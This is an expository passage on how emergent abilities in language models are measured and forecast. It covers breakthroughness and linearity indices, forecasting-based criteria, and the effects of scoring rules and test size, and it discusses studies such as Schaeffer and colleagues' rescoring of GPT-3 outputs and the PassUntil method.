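A tester can also turn a very low breakthroughness score into a very high one by including more models that fail. The family that scored 0, 0, 50 and 100% had a breakthroughness of 2. If the developer adds two even smaller models that score 0 and 0.2%, the six scores are 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 50 and 100%, the median step is 0.2 points and breakthroughness is 500.

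### Twelve steady tasks and six sudden ones

Researchers have mostly used the indices to choose curves for closer study. Zhao and colleagues used them to find the most sudden and the steadiest curves among hundreds of training runs that differed only in their random seeds. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used them to compare two groups of tasks.

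Xia and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available language models, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two worked examples in each prompt. They selected 12 tasks with a linearity pattern and 6 with a breakthroughness pattern, leaving 56 in neither group.

They found that the two indices were "not sufficient" to identify the patterns, so they also checked the curves by eye. Their appendix prints "arg max" twice in the signed range, so copying the formulas as written would make every score zero.

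They then examined how performance on the two groups of tasks changes during training. For each model size, they used between 18 and 36 checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), 147 in total. They plotted accuracy against perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

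Average accuracy on the linearity tasks rose gradually as perplexity fell. On the breakthroughness tasks, it rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8. At about the same point, a gap began to open in the two largest models between the perplexities of correct and incorrect answers. Xia and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves because this gap widens. The gap can widen without the incorrect answers becoming less probable. On the linearity tasks, for example, correct and incorrect answers both became more probable for most of training, and their perplexities separated only towards the end.

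When Xia and colleagues plotted each breakthroughness task separately, performance grew smoothly over training, even though it appeared to jump between the finished models. This suggests that some of the suddenness comes from having only six finished models to compare. Although a partly trained large model differs from a small one, it is a reasonable substitute here because models of different sizes had similar average accuracy on the 74 tasks when their perplexity was the same.

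The evidence for smooth growth is weaker than it first appears, because accuracy on individual tasks fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, making it hard to tell a gradual rise from a fairly quick one. The group's average also has a visible turning point at a perplexity of 8, so "smooth" can't mean a constant rate of improvement here.

Researchers who choose the 6 most sudden-looking curves out of 74, with only six noisy points on each, will also tend to choose some tasks on which the finished models scored unusually high or low by chance. With more data, those curves would look more gradual whether or not the abilities were emergent. The manual check may have removed some of these cases, but it would not have removed those in which a lucky score made the curve convincing.

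The same task can also be classified differently in different evaluations. Figure-of-speech detection is one of the 12 linearity tasks for OPT, but Berti and colleagues say that BIG-bench's creators found it had high breakthroughness. Matching Swahili and English proverbs is one of the 6 breakthroughness tasks for OPT, but Berti and colleagues say that it was not emergent in Google's LaMDA family. These disagreements could come from the models, the prompts or noise. A breakthroughness score therefore describes a task only as tested in a particular way on a particular set of models.

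### A cut-off of 100

Using breakthroughness as a criterion for emergence requires a cut-off score. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the index across BIG-bench to see whether emergence is associated with particular scoring rules, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 rules. They do not give their cut-off alongside the formula, but Berti and colleagues report that it was 100.

This standard is demanding because the typical step has to be less than 1% of the range. A task on which four models score 5%, 6%, 7% and 90% has a breakthroughness of 85 and would not qualify, even though the jump to 90% is very clear.

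A perfectly straight line would also exceed a cut-off of 100 if the family had 102 models. On a test with 100 items, each marked right or wrong, any two different accuracies are at least one percentage point apart. If the number of steps between models is odd, the median step is therefore either zero or at least one point, so breakthroughness is either undefined or at most 100, however sudden the improvement.

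Berti and colleagues object that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as emergent too. The curve 5, 6, 7, 90 supports their objection, but their own example, with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90%, has a breakthroughness of 8.5, which is too low even for the range they propose. A cut-off low enough to include that four-model jump would also include the smoother eight-model curve for the GPT-3 word puzzle, which has a breakthroughness of 13, so lowering the cut-off cannot separate the two.

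A strict cut-off probably helped Schaeffer and colleagues' case, since it reduces the number of scoring rules under which anything looks emergent. But because the score, as they write, "only suggests emergence", they also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, which supported the same conclusion. Their best-known figure, that two scoring rules account for more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, comes from that list.

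Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues as showing that 8% of the BIG-bench datasets with high breakthroughness remain emergent. The 8% seems to be the remainder after the 92%. If so, it describes Wei's labels rather than breakthroughness scores.

Using the index as a screen also makes no allowance for chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to 88,000 combinations, although their paper puts the total at about a million. With so many curves, a few would probably get high scores by luck even if no ability ever emerged. A breakthroughness score has no margin of error, so a reader can't identify those curves from the score alone.

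### Sudden compared with the other steps

The invented curves used earlier to separate the three senses of "emergent" can also show which of those senses the indices measure. Each curve covers five models, so a straight line scores 4.

| Invented curve (scores in %) | Linearity | Breakthroughness | Absent, then present? | Forecast missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb: 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 | yes | no |
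| Jump, forecast: 0, 0, 2, 98, 100 | 2.1 | 50 | yes | no |
| Jump, not forecast: 0, 0, 2, 98, 100 | 2.1 | 50 | yes | yes |
| Late acceleration: 30, 35, 40, 55, 70 | 3.6 | 3.6 | no | yes |

Breakthroughness identifies jumps in scores, but it does not test whether smaller models lacked the ability. A steady climb from zero gets no higher a breakthroughness score than a steady climb from any other starting point. The formula also doesn't include the chance level. Adding 10 points to each of the scores 5, 10, 20 and 90 leaves breakthroughness at 8.5, although the smallest model now answers 15% of the questions correctly. Dividing the original scores by ten also leaves it at 8.5, although the best model then answers only 9% correctly.

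Breakthroughness also does not measure whether anyone could have predicted the rise. The two jumps have the same breakthroughness, although a forecaster missed only one of them, and the late acceleration has slightly lower breakthroughness than a straight line, although a forecaster missed it. A forecast uses the smaller models' scores to predict those of the larger models, whereas calculating breakthroughness requires the largest models' scores.

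The breakthroughness score measures suddenness only in a relative sense. A high score means that the total change in performance is large compared with the typical difference between neighbouring models in the set the tester chose. The formula does not include how much the scale increased, so it cannot fully test sharpness.

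## Predictable loss and unpredicted specific abilities

Forecasting a larger model's cross-entropy loss is much easier than forecasting its score on a particular test. The thesis of Ganguli and colleagues' paper is that loss over a broad range of text improves predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, while performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly". This combination worries them because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, but a harmful ability could be absent from every smaller model a developer has tested and then appear in the next one.

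### A small slice of the average

Both halves of the thesis can be true because any one task accounts for very few of the tokens that go into the average loss. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A developer trains a model with ten times the compute of the last one, and the average loss falls from 2.00 to 1.78. Meanwhile, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to a sum goes from 1% to 90%, so the loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Their contribution to the fall in the average is

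(4.6 − 0.1) / 100,000 = 0.000045,

or about one five-thousandth of the total drop of 0.22. An arithmetic test would show a jump from near zero to a high score, but nobody could find it by looking at the loss curve.

The loss curve could look smooth even if every ability appeared in a jump. For example, a text might consist of 1,000 equally common kinds of problem, where the loss on each kind drops by 4.5 all at once at some model size. If 50 kinds drop at different points during a tenfold increase in compute, the average loss falls by 50 × 4.5 / 1,000 = 0.225, in 50 steps of 0.0045 each. On a plot, those steps would look like a steady decline.

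The loss would also decline steadily if all 1,000 kinds improved gradually. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence of whether a particular ability improves gradually or abruptly, and researchers have to test for abilities separately. Ganguli and colleagues say it is not clear when or why abrupt jumps happen. They compare loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the weather on one day. The comparison explains why an average is easier to predict than one of its parts, but not why an ability would stay flat for a long time and then rise.

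Developers can predict even loss only if they train the small models well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When they tried only 4 combinations at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings, so a developer who tunes them carelessly may mispredict even a larger model's loss.

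### Exam questions and computer programs

Besides GPT-3's addition scores, Ganguli and colleagues give two examples of abrupt improvement. One is on the MMLU exams, where guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scores under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scores 60%. GPT-3 shows a similar but smaller rise.

Those sizes are far apart. If a 6-billion-parameter model scored 30%, the average gain up to 280 billion would be about 18 points per tenfold increase in size, not much more than the 15 points in the invented steady climb. MMLU is also an odd example of a tiny slice because it averages 57 topics. That average should be fairly smooth unless many of the topics improve at about the same scale, perhaps because they all depend on a shared skill, such as handling multiple-choice questions.

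The other example comes from Google models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. This share had increased very little over the previous two orders of magnitude of model size.

A simple rule would have predicted this apparent jump. If the score is proportional to the number of parameters, a model with 138 billion parameters should score 6 × 138 / 68 ≈ 12%. By the same rule, a model with 6.8 billion would score 0.6% and one with 0.68 billion 0.06%, so with model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve would look flat for a long way before turning upwards. Two scores are far too few to establish such a rule, but they do show that the 13% would have surprised someone who extended the flat part of the curve and not someone who expected proportional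 growth.

### A criterion based on forecasts

Ganguli and colleagues do not say how anyone should have tried to predict these scores. To turn unpredictability into a usable test for emergence, researchers have to name the forecasting method, say which models' results it may use, decide how large an error to allow, and state whether anyone made the forecast before seeing the larger model's score. An ability is then emergent, for that method and those models, if

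actual score − forecast score > allowed error.

The formula counts only forecasts that are too low. A method can also fail by predicting an ability that never appears, but nobody would call the missing ability emergent.

Whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on which models are used to make the forecast. On GPT-3's three-digit addition, a straight-line forecast that leaves out the 13-billion-parameter model misses the largest model's score by 79 points, while one that includes it misses by 42. If the allowed error is 50 points, the ability is emergent under the first forecast but not the second. The size gap also matters, because it is easier to predict the performance of a model twice as large than one a hundred times larger.

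The allowed error has to be larger than the effect of luck. On a test with 100 items, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 5 points too high or too low. Someone who allowed an error of only 2 points would mistake many lucky scores for emergent abilities.

A researcher who already knows the larger model's score can try several curves and keep the one that fits, so a curve fitted to all the results is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted them. In a held-out test, researchers hide the larger models' scores, fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and compare its predictions with the hidden ones. This is better evidence, but they may still have chosen their method after seeing how well it did. The most convincing evidence is a forecast published before the larger model's results existed.

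### A straight line and a sigmoid

The choice of method matters most for curves that bend. A common alternative to the straight line is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off near 100%. Its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = a + b × log₁₀(N),

where p is the score as a fraction, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to the smaller models. Rearranging gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds of the score. On a sigmoid, the log-odds rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, so the forecaster converts the scores to log-odds, extends a straight line through them and converts the result back.

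In the invented example below, the log-odds are −6, −4 and −2 for the three smallest models and keep rising by 2 at each step. Both forecasters see only those three scores.

| Invented example (scores in %) | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 88.1 |
| Straight-line forecast | | | | 16.3 | 22.2 |
| Sigmoid forecast | | | | 50.0 | 88.1 |

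If the allowed error is 10 points, this ability is emergent under the straight-line forecast, which misses by 34 and 66 points, but not under the sigmoid forecast.

A straight line sometimes forecasts better than a sigmoid. On the steady climb of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60%, a sigmoid through the scores of 15% and 30% predicts 51% and 72% for the two largest models, while a straight line predicts the correct 45% and 60%. Sigmoid forecasts are also sensitive to chance variation when scores are low, because small differences near zero are large differences in log-odds. For example, if only the two smallest models in the table were tested on 2,000 items, they should get about 5 and 36 right, which gives a forecast of about 50% at 100 billion parameters. Scores of 7 and 30 would lower the forecast to 22%, and scores of 3 and 42 would raise it to 81%, though all of these counts are within about one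 standard error of the expected ones.

### Filling in gaps and predicting larger models

Tests on real results also show that the accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the information available to the forecaster. Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models in six families, for *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023). They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of worked examples in the prompt.

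Accuracy was measured by the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores, which gives a typical error, and by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average score.

| Results hidden from the predictor | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 5.0 | 0.95 |
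| Every result for some pairings of family and task | 7.4 | 0.89 |
| A block of tasks for some whole families | 8.4 | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 13.1 | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model | 27.1 | 0.15 |

With random hiding, R² was 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent and 0.95 on the rest, so the emergent tasks were almost as easy to predict. But random hiding leaves closely related scores visible. If the predictor has a model's scores with one worked example and with three, it can easily estimate the score with two. One of the five most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic, although Wei and colleagues list it as emergent and it has high breakthroughness. Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned the jump from other model families or other prompts. Predicting scores this way is useful for filling gaps in a table of results, but it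 does not forecast abilities that no model has yet shown.

The last two rows come closer to the forecast criterion because the predictor has to predict a larger model's results, and it did much worse at this. Its typical error for the largest PaLM model was 27 points, compared with about 29 for always guessing that model's average score. PaLM comes in only three sizes, so the predictor had two smaller models from the same family to train on, which may partly explain the poor result. When Ye and colleagues let the predictor train on a tenth of the large model's results, R² rose to 0.68 for PaLM and 0.88 for GPT-3.

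When the predictor failed badly in tests that hid some pairings of model family and task from it, it often predicted too high a score, and sometimes a sudden rise that did not happen. Ye and colleagues chose these cases for their low R², which favours tasks where the true scores barely changed, so the sample may make such errors look more common than they are.

### Forecasts from a model's other scores

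Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, much more successfully predicted performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so three summary scores captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted a sigmoid that converts a model's three summary scores into a predicted score on the target task.

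For most tasks, they fitted the sigmoid to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They then tested it on 30 models trained with more compute. Many of the weaker models were already near-perfect at arithmetic, which made the forecast too easy. For the arithmetic tasks, they therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a mathematics benchmark from the inputs.

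Their formula for three-digit subtraction shows how steep a predicted rise can be. With p for accuracy, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.50 × log₁₀(C) − 8.92.

C is the training compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question. The predicted accuracy is 16% at the arithmetic cut-off (C = 21) and 84% at four times that compute (C = 84). Ruan and colleagues report that the stronger models' scores matched their predictions well, and that forecasts from training compute alone had much larger errors. The team could often predict where accuracy would rise using only models that scored slightly above chance. Subtraction therefore looks like a real case of a jump that careful forecasting can predict.

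They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and, that September, tested the formulas' predictions on 20 models released in the meantime, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. The predictions for grade-school mathematics problems with plain prompting were somewhat off, but still better than predictions from compute.

However, these forecasts start from the new model's own scores on other benchmarks, so someone must first train and test the model. A developer can then use them to estimate how it will do on a task that nobody has run yet. A regulator who wants to know what a planned model will be able to do also needs a prediction of its summary scores from the planned compute. Within a family, the main summary score follows compute closely, with R² above 0.9, but estimating the relationship takes several models trained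 in the same way. When Ruan and colleagues tried to forecast task scores directly from compute within one family, they usually needed at least five models, and even then the results were mixed. For both the OPT and Qwen1.5 families, the forecast was accurate on one task and wrong on another.

The method also failed to match the actual trend on a task of converting text to phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the benchmarks measures anything similar. On questions in Persian, few of the weaker models scored above chance, and the margin of error was wide. The method therefore needs benchmarks that cover the relevant skills and some weaker models that already score above chance.

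### Finetuning as an early signal

Prediction is harder when every available model still scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetune current models on a task to try to predict when a future model will score above chance on it. They found that finetuned models start to improve at a smaller scale than models with few-shot prompts, and that more finetuning data lowers this scale further. By measuring how the scale changes as they reduce the amount of data, they can estimate the scale needed with almost none, which is the few-shot case.

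They use pre-training loss as the measure of scale and describe each curve as a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score before any improvement, A is the steepness of the slope and E is the loss at which improvement begins. If B is 25%, E is 1.8 and A is 100 points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and a model with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. The starting point depends on the number of finetuning examples, D, through

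E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that they fit to the finetuning results. Putting in the number of examples in the few-shot prompt gives the forecast.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, with four benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formula only to partly and fully trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, whose few-shot scores were at or near chance. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true starting points. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, their standard for success.

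A forecast could meet that standard and still be wrong by a factor of about three in compute, because loss changes slowly with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11%, as in the earlier power-law example, going from a loss of 1.9 to 1.8 takes about three times the compute. Some of the forecasts were much closer than the standard required.

To test how early they could have made the forecasts, the researchers removed the best-trained versions of the small model step by step. The forecasts still worked when the best remaining model had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on mathematics. The margin was smaller on grammar (2.3 times) and common-sense questions (1.9 times). With only weaker models, the forecasts failed, sometimes by a wide margin. On mathematics, one forecast also narrowly failed between two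 that succeeded.

These are held-out tests, since the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues also compared different formulas on the same four benchmarks and found theirs generally did best, so the reported errors may be somewhat lower than they would be on a new task. The method predicts only where improvement starts, not how high the score will go.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" includes one forecast about a model that did not exist. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 0.16% and the two smaller models solved 0.04%. After finetuning all three, the researchers predicted that a Llama 2 model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

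Even a correct warning that an ability will appear at four times the current compute gives a developer little notice when the next model may use ten times as much. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI has predicted some abilities at a thousand times the compute, but smaller models already showed those abilities.

### How often simple trends fail

Researchers usually report successful forecasts for only a handful of tasks, which may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models in 2024. They checked whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a line closely.

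Lourie and colleagues sorted complete curves and did not hide the larger models, so their results do not show that forecasts failed on the other 61% of tasks, and a close fit does not prove that anyone could have predicted the result from the smaller models. The other 28 tasks are not all emergent. On some of them scores fell as loss improved, and on others they went up and down, were very noisy or showed no trend. Only one group, which the paper calls "breakthrough", followed a sigmoid more closely than a line. Lourie and colleagues regard sigmoids as difficult to extrapolate, and the example with 2,000 test items shows why. The subtraction forecasts show that it can be done when some of the weaker models have started to improve.

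The trend for a task can also depend on how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two sets of experiments, which shared some training data but used different model designs, prompts and question formats. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one set but followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Improvement was visible in the other set, which covered a wider range.

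## How the scoring rule and the number of test items change the verdict

A model's test score depends on the scoring rule as well as on its answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps in ability are artifacts, mainly of scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer, and to a lesser extent of tests with too few items to detect a weak ability. They claim that some published examples disappear when researchers score the same answers differently, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

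### From smooth loss to a late rise

Their explanation starts with a model family whose cross-entropy loss on the tokens of an answer falls as a power law. With N for the number of parameters, and b and c for positive constants,

loss per token = (N / c)^(−b).

Because loss is a negative log probability, the probability p of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss).

Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

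expected exact match ≈ p^L.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent and use the formula as an approximation.

Token edit distance is a more forgiving rule that counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is L × (1 − p), which is the average number of wrong tokens. Answers that are too long or too short make it somewhat higher.

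For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. The two improvements are equal when measured by edit distance. But if token errors are independent, exact-match accuracy rises by 14 percentage points with the first improvement and 42 with the second.

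The next table adds model size, using an invented family of models in which b is 0.5 and the smallest model has a loss of 2 per token.

| Invented family | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| One token right | 14% | 53% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| All five tokens right | 0.005% | 4% | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Expected wrong tokens | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

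Exact match stays near zero for the first two models, while the single-token success rate almost quadruples. A tester who saw only exact match would probably record the ability as absent at 0.1 billion parameters, barely present at 1 billion and well established at 100 billion.

However, the exact-match curve is no steeper than the single-token curve when the scale axis is logarithmic. The total loss on five tokens is five times the loss on one, and when b is 0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to cut its loss by a factor of five. The five-token curve is therefore the single-token curve shifted right by a factor of 25. If loss follows a power law, exact match mostly delays the rise, and the long flat stretch before it makes the rise look sudden.

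Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. The multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise, whereas the Brier score uses the probability itself. On a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. If four successive models assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51 to the correct option, their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, but their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average grade over a test will jump in the same way if the probability of the correct option passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size.

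### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, exact match appeared to jump as the models got larger, but token edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. Answer length also had roughly the predicted effect, with each extra token multiplying exact match by a similar factor and adding a similar amount to the edit distance.

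Berti and colleagues dispute that the edit-distance curves are smooth and point to irregularities at several answer lengths. Four models are too few to tell whether the curves are smooth, because the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a sudden improvement somewhere in that gap would look the same as a gradual one.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to grade arithmetic. It matters less for Schaeffer and colleagues, who need only a measure of how many tokens the model gets right.

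For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to rely on published scores. The abilities that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent appeared under only 4 of the 39 scoring rules, and two of those rules, exact match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if emergence were a property of a model family's ability at a task, it should appear under every reasonable scoring rule.

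These counts are suggestive but hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each rule. If 92% of all its tasks used exact match or multiple choice grade, we would expect about 92% of the emergent ones to use them too. The 39 rules also don't all score the same abilities, since eight have names that refer to bias, stereotypes or fairness. Better evidence comes from tasks scored under several rules, where a jump under one rule is missing under another.

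BIG-bench had kept the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could score the same outputs with a different metric. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and they say that one of them, proverb matching, was not emergent in LaMDA to begin with.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. With groups of up to ten images, the smooth rise turned into an apparent jump. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can create the appearance of emergence, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way.

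### An elbow in the loss

The explanation depends on task loss falling smoothly. On the six emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues checked with LaMDA models, loss improved before the scores rose, which supports the claim that scoring rules can hide progress. But on the three tasks with written answers (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and converting phonetic symbols to text), loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose sharply.

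An elbow in the cross-entropy loss curve is a problem for Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation because their model assumes that this loss is smooth. If the loss also bends, the scoring rule cannot be the whole cause of the jump. Wei later wrote that loss was slightly smoother than exact match for modified arithmetic, but that loss on the phonetic task still had a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

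GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition also seem to bend sharply upward as model size increases. If every sum had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the success rate per digit would be the cube root of the exact-match score. That gives 11% for the 125-million-parameter model, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This rate rises by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size up to 6.7 billion parameters, and by about 51 points per tenfold increase after that. The calculation is crude, because about half of the sums have four digits and a failure to carry affects neighbouring digits. Even so, allowing for the all-or-nothing scoring still leaves a pronounced bend.

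On the three multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, the average log probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers moved together among the smaller models and separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. Before that point, a lower loss on the correct answer did not raise accuracy because the incorrect answers were also becoming more likely.

Wei and colleagues also tried scoring rules that give partial credit. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all compare the output with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not make a rule smooth. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, so the score is zero if any share is zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence.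 In their simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. This weakens the evidence for emergence from partial-credit scoring, but the simulations did not cover BLEURT and the reply does not explain the elbows in the loss.

Later studies have also found abrupt changes under continuous measures, and Berti and colleagues describe three of them. Du and colleagues found tipping points under the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs fell into separate clusters under a continuous score. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that, as measured by loss, models began to learn the facts abruptly at a certain model size. So although a sharp rise in exact match is weak evidence of a sharp change in the model, the underlying change may not be smooth.

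### Zero out of a hundred

A test with too few items can also make an ability look absent. Its resolution, the smallest score difference it can show, is one divided by the number of items. A 100-item test has a resolution of 1%, so it cannot record a score of 0.24%.

That is the true accuracy of a model that gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.3, since 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. The chance that it fails all 100 items is

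(1 − 0.00243)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The model will score exactly zero on the test about 78% of the time. The tester needs about 1,230 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. If the answers had ten tokens instead of five, the tester would need about half a million items.

The same 100 items contain 500 tokens, enough to measure a per-token success rate of 30% to within about 2 points. Scoring individual tokens detects weak abilities partly because it extracts more information from each question. Exact match discards most of that information, so it needs much larger tests to compensate.

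When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance on both tasks, even by exact match. Small models that had seemed to lack the ability therefore had a little of it. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as their formula predicts.

They plotted these results with a logarithmic vertical axis, which gives a rise from 0.1% to 1% as much room as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that this hides a jump in accuracy. On the longer answers, accuracy rises from below 10% in models of roughly 10 billion parameters to nearly 100% in models of roughly 100 billion. Berti and colleagues are right that the extra test items do not make this rise smaller. The logarithmic axis shows that the small models' scores are above zero and increasing, but it is a poor way to judge how much their usefulness changes.

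The result undermines a strict reading of the absence-to-presence criterion. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so sampling from it enough times will eventually produce the correct answer to any written question. A tester could therefore find almost any ability in almost any model, so "absent" has to mean below some useful level.

### Sampling until an answer passes

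Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to measure very low success rates without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question again and again until a set number of answers, r, have passed. If that takes K attempts, the score is

PassUntil score = r / K.

Sampling usually stops after r correct answers, where r is 1 or 2, or after about 100,000 attempts. With r = 1, if the first correct answer arrives on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%. Calculating the rate from the token probabilities of one reference answer could leave out other correct answers, as well as the same answer written with different tokens.

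Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models passed some tests only around 1 in 100,000 times, but pass rates rose steadily with size. They used essentially the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues to forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's scores from those of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They tried fitting one curve to each test. They also tried fitting one to each question, because easy questions approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For questions with too few passes, they used the loss on the reference answer to help estimate the pass rate.

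| Test (training series) | Actual score | Forecast, one curve per test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming problems (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first programming forecast, which has a relative error of 0.05%. The same method's forecast for the film task is 19% too high. Both forecasts are good for such low scores, and researchers often cite the film task as emergent. But the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the one before it, and it still names the film correctly less than once in 300 attempts. The experiment shows that scores that look like zero can follow a predictable trend, but not that the trend continues through the later jump.

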